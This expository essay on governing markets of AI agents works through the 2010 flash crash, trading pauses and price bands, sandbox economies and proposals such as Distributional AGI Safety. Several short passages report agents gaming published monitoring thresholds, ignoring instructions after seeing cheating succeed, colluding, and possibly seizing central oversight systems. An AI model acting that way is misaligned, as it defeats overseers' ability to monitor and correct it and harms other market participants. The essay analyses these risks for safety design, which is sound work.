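Allocating resources centrally requires far more knowledge than setting rules centrally. A planner who divides processor time among a million agents has to decide what each one gets and revise those decisions whenever conditions change. An authority can instead write one rule, such as the rule for a second-price auction or Ethereum's fee formula, and have software apply it to every transaction.

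Miller and Drexler's proposals always included such rules. *Markets and Computation* describes local decisions in a market economy as "guided by price signals and constrained by general rules". Their own design has a minimal "legal" framework that no program can opt out of, and it leaves room for the islands of central direction they expected. Agents can choose what to trade and at what price, but they must respect property. How many more rules a market needs is a harder question.

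### The case for few rules

Rule-setters face a version of Hayek's knowledge problem. Anyone who limits how far a price may move in a minute has to pick a number, and the right number may differ between goods and between days. A limit that is too tight blocks trades that reflect real news, and one that is too loose has no effect. Traders on the spot can take account of conditions that the rule-setter didn't foresee.

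An authority with power over every agent is a single point of failure. If it can freeze any account, an attacker who takes it over can freeze them all. When agents judge their trading partners for themselves, some will survive a mistake that ruins others. They can also adapt without waiting for a new rule, as Hogg and Huberman's agents did when rewards made them diverse enough for the system to stabilize.

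*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that total welfare in traffic was greatest under decentralised competition. Planners who directly controlled most of the vehicles could not find strategies that both served each participant's interests and withstood competition. This is an argument against central allocation on those roads, but not against rules such as speed limits.

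### Harm that no trader has reason to prevent

A minimal framework is enough only if trades don't hurt anyone else. Miller and Drexler expected little such harm inside a computer system, but *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which agents fill a shared database with near-duplicate text, making searches slower and less accurate for everyone who uses it.

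Suppose 1,000 agents use the database, and one redundant entry costs each of them 0.01 units. The agent that adds the entry bears 0.01 units, and the others together bear 9.99. Tomašev and colleagues propose an upload fee that rises with the entry's similarity to existing entries. A company that owns the database has both the authority and a reason to charge such a fee, but no one has both for the open web.

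Unequal bargaining power can also persist when every agent follows the property rules. In Anthropic's employee market, the stronger model gained its owner about $2.50 on a typical item. At that rate, 1,000 deals would gain the owner $2,500, which could be spent on an even better agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns of this feedback loop and predicts that agents will negotiate so often that small advantages add up quickly.

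Each trader has even less reason to help prevent system-wide failures. For example, suppose a crash would cost each of 50 traders 1,000 units and cost outsiders 50,000 in total. Trading more slowly would cost one trader 20 units and reduce the chance of the crash by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would save the trader 1 unit on average and save everyone together 100, so no trader slows down, even though all 50 would gain from a rule requiring them all to.

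### How automated trading fed the 2010 crash

On 6 May 2010, US share indexes fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their findings. The fall began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

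A mutual-fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, but this program took about 20 minutes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
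| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% as high-frequency traders resell contracts to one another |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes, with prices rising |

High-frequency traders are automated firms that buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They bought many of the fund's contracts and then resold them. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

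This trading made volume a misleading signal for the fund's program. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a 9% target means selling 900 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the target rises to 3,600, even though no buyer has arrived who will keep them. A seller that took price into account would have had a reason to slow down.

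*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, compared trading on the day of the crash with the three days before. High-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. Together with slower intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. An earlier version, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. The trigger remained in dispute for years. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) lists the mutual fund, high-frequency trading, typing errors and a futures trader in London as rival explanations.

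In a sense, the traders had been regulating themselves. Each limited its own risk, and many firms in the share market had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. These precautions were sensible for each firm, but when many firms withdrew at once, hardly any buyers were left. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and shares sold for a penny. The exchanges and the industry's regulator, FINRA, later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

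### What did the five-second pause do?

The pause came from a rule that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already built into its trading software. Many investors leave stop orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The software pauses trading when a chain of these orders would move the price beyond a set range, which was 6 index points for the E-mini.

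During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a single price for reopening. The exchange set the rules, but it didn't choose the price or tell anyone to buy, so allocation remained decentralized.

According to CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report* (2010), the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders. The company had an interest in praising its own system, but the regulators' staff agreed that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause. The fund's program kept selling for another five minutes while prices rose, which suggests that the recovery depended more on buyers returning than on a seller leaving.

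If 50 firms each pause trading on their own, sell orders keep arriving while buyers are away. An exchange can avoid this by pausing everyone at once and bringing buyers and sellers back in the same auction.

The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped, but with only one crash to judge from, prices might have turned anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought five seconds could be too short after major news. In a market of language-model agents, a pause would also need to give the agents time to read new information and respond. Even then, copies of the same model might make the same choice when trading resumed.

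### Nine years of adjusting the rules

In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price had moved 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger the pause. Its replacement, limit up-limit down, began in April 2013 and blocks trades outside a band around the recent price. Cooley's *SEC Approves Two Pilot Programs to Address Market Volatility* explains that a five-minute pause follows if trading can't return to the band within 15 seconds. Investment Executive reports that the SEC also lowered the threshold for halting the whole stock market and shortened the halts.

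The exchanges and FINRA wrote the plan, and American regulation calls them self-regulatory organisations. But this kind of self-regulation differs from order that emerges among traders, because these organisations can bind every trader who uses the market and need the SEC's approval to change the plan.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the bands permanent and reviewed the evidence. When a price reached the edge of its band, the episode ended within five seconds more than 90% of the time. Using some methods, SEC economists found that the bands reduced extreme temporary price swings more than the 2010 pauses had. Another study found more pauses and cancelled trades among shares outside the main group, but it covered a period when the system sometimes started from a poor reference price.

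The rules also caused problems. The bands used to narrow each morning at 9:45, which set off pauses even in calm markets. On 24 August 2015, trading in some shares paused repeatedly because they had reopened at inaccurate prices. The exchanges therefore agreed that trading could resume only after an auction on a share's main exchange. Keeping the bands narrow from the opening would prevent more mistaken trades, but by one estimate it could quadruple the number of times prices hit the limits.

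This history supports both sides. The rule-setters did not know enough to set the right numbers at first, as Hayek's argument would suggest. They improved the numbers by collecting data that no single trader had reason to collect. The rules also covered only the share market. In a summary for the LSE business blog, Kirilenko and colleagues point out that prices in the US government bond market made a similar sudden jump in October 2014.

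### Sandboxes for agent economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* treats the 2010 crash as a warning about what could happen when AI agents trade faster than people can follow. Its central idea is the sandbox economy, a set of linked markets where agents trade with one another. Such an economy is intentional if someone builds it for a purpose, and emergent if it grows out of many separate decisions. It is permeable if events inside it easily affect the human economy, and impermeable if they don't.

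| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Anthropic's market, in which employees exchanged real goods | Microsoft's simulated marketplace |
| Emergent | Agents that buy services from one another through x402 | A market that people find too awkward to trade with |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an emergent and highly permeable agent economy unless people change course. A fully permeable one would be the ordinary economy with AI agents in it. They suggest giving agents a separate currency to partly insulate the ordinary economy. A daily limit on exchanging that currency for dollars would slow the spread of a crash among the agents, though owners would still lose the value of their agents' credits.

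A sealed market would be safe for outsiders but almost useless to them. Each company therefore gains by connecting its agents to real customers, and no single company can keep the whole economy sealed. An intentional sandbox needs a collective decision, which separate agents pursuing their owners' interests are unlikely to reach.

### Equal budgets for unequal agents

To limit inequality inside a sandbox, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an auction that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin devised for thinking about justice. Each user gets the same amount of agent currency, and the agents bid for shared resources such as computing power or data. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would rather have another user's purchases and leftover currency than their own.

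Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits, and a second-price auction sells a fast processing slot and then a data set. Ana values the slot at 80 credits and the data at 30, while Ben values them at 60 and 50. Ana wins the slot for 60 and has 40 credits left. Ben wins the data for 30 and has 70 left. Counting both purchases and remaining credits, each values their own position at 120 and the other's at 100, so neither envies the other.

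Now suppose Ben's agent misjudges the data and bids only 20 for it. Ana wins both items and has 20 credits left. Ben keeps his 100 credits, but he would value Ana's items and remaining credits at 60 + 50 + 20 = 130. Equal budgets don't make up for a weaker agent, a limitation that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

Equal budgets also bring back the problem of false identities. If every agent received a grant, one owner could run 1,000 agents and collect 1,000 budgets. The proposal therefore requires proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human being. Existing systems include BrightID, which relies on connections to people it has already verified, and Worldcoin, which scans the iris.

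### Who is behind an agent?

In most trades, a record of an agent's behaviour matters more than proof of a unique person behind it. *Virtual Agent Economies* proposes verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements that an agent can carry between markets. A marketplace might sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 sales, and a buyer elsewhere could check the signature. The buyer would still have to trust the marketplace's count, which may include sales between agents with the same owner.

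Credentials can reveal more than an owner wants to share. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the facts behind it. An agent could use one to show that it can afford a $200 purchase without disclosing its $1,000 budget. That would stop the seller from raising the price to match the budget.

The two proposals differ on who should control identities. *Virtual Agent Economies* describes identifiers that owners or agents control without a central authority. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for a central market directory that ties each agent, including any that other agents create, to an owner with a verified legal identity. The directory would make it easier to find the person responsible for a fraud and harder for one owner to pose as many different owners. It would not reveal tacit collusion between sellers with different owners.

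### Four layers of protection

*Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, able to do any task people routinely do, will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than a single system. Testing each agent alone might then miss what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation.

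The proposed circuit breakers extend the 2010 pause. Software would watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking over a resource. It could first raise fees or slow down particular agents, and stop all non-essential activity only in an emergency. AI overseers would handle routine cases and pass the hardest ones to people. If a million trades an hour produced 1,000 warnings and software settled 99% of them, people would examine the remaining ten.

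Layers of defense protect well only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss 10% of attacks independently, one attack in 10,000 gets through, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Language models tend to make similar errors, so overseers built on the same models as the traders could miss the same attacks the traders miss.

Tomašev and colleagues also want to hide the conditions that trigger an intervention, because agents could learn to stay just below a published limit. But too much secrecy can make traders hold back, as some did in the 2010 crash because they didn't know which trades the exchanges would cancel. A market could keep secret the warning signs that prompt an investigation and still publish its rules for pausing trading and cancelling trades.

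### Who could enforce the rules?

Agents need computing power, places to trade and ways to pay. Far fewer organisations supply these than there are agents, so a rule-setter can regulate the suppliers instead of every agent.

| Measure | Who could enforce it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses and price bands | Marketplaces, with a regulator to coordinate them | Good for share trading, but not from markets of language-model agents |
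| Spending limits and frozen accounts | Payment firms | A limit caps the loss from a false command, but a wrongful freeze can hurt an honest owner |
| Identities tied to owners | Marketplaces and payment firms, using legal records from states | Signatures are reliable, but the link to an owner depends on the initial check |
| Deposits that cheats lose | Marketplaces or independent holders of the money | The incentive works if someone can prove the cheating |
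| Fees for harm to others | Owners of shared resources | Ethereum's fee controls congestion, but the quality of information is harder to measure |
| Quotas on computing power | Cloud companies and other compute providers | Google's Borg enforces quotas, but on programs that Google owns |
| Liability and insurance | States, courts and insurers | Company law already holds a group responsible as one body |

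Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures still need development. Each enforcer's reach is also limited. A cloud company can't cut off an agent that runs on its owner's machines, and an agent that one marketplace expels can move to another. A state can require marketplaces to share rules, but only within its borders unless it coordinates with other states.

Competition can weaken enforcement too. If safety checks raise the price of a service from 1.0 to 1.2 units and buyers can't see the difference, they will choose the unchecked service. Certificates could let buyers recognise the safer one, and insurers could charge its owner less. Neither would help much if the harm fell on outsiders, because the buyer would have little reason to pay extra. A legal requirement is most useful in those cases.

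A written rule may also achieve little without penalties. *Institutional AI*, a 2026 proposal for governing markets of language-model agents, sets out a comparison between agents with no rule against collusion, agents with a ban written into their instructions, and agents that face enforced sanctions. After each round, agents in the last group learn whether they are clear, under review, penalised or rehabilitated. The hypothesis is that sanctions reduce collusion because they change which actions are profitable. The comparison is important because the agents in Vaid's experiments often ignored written instructions once they had seen cheating succeed.

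Strong enforcement brings back the single point of failure. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take over the central systems and turn them against everyone else. To guard against this, the researchers suggest several independent overseers, but these can disagree when a crash leaves only seconds to act. Limiting what an overseer can do reduces the danger more directly. In 2010, the exchange's software could stop all E-mini trading for five seconds, but it couldn't take a trader's money or decide who would buy.
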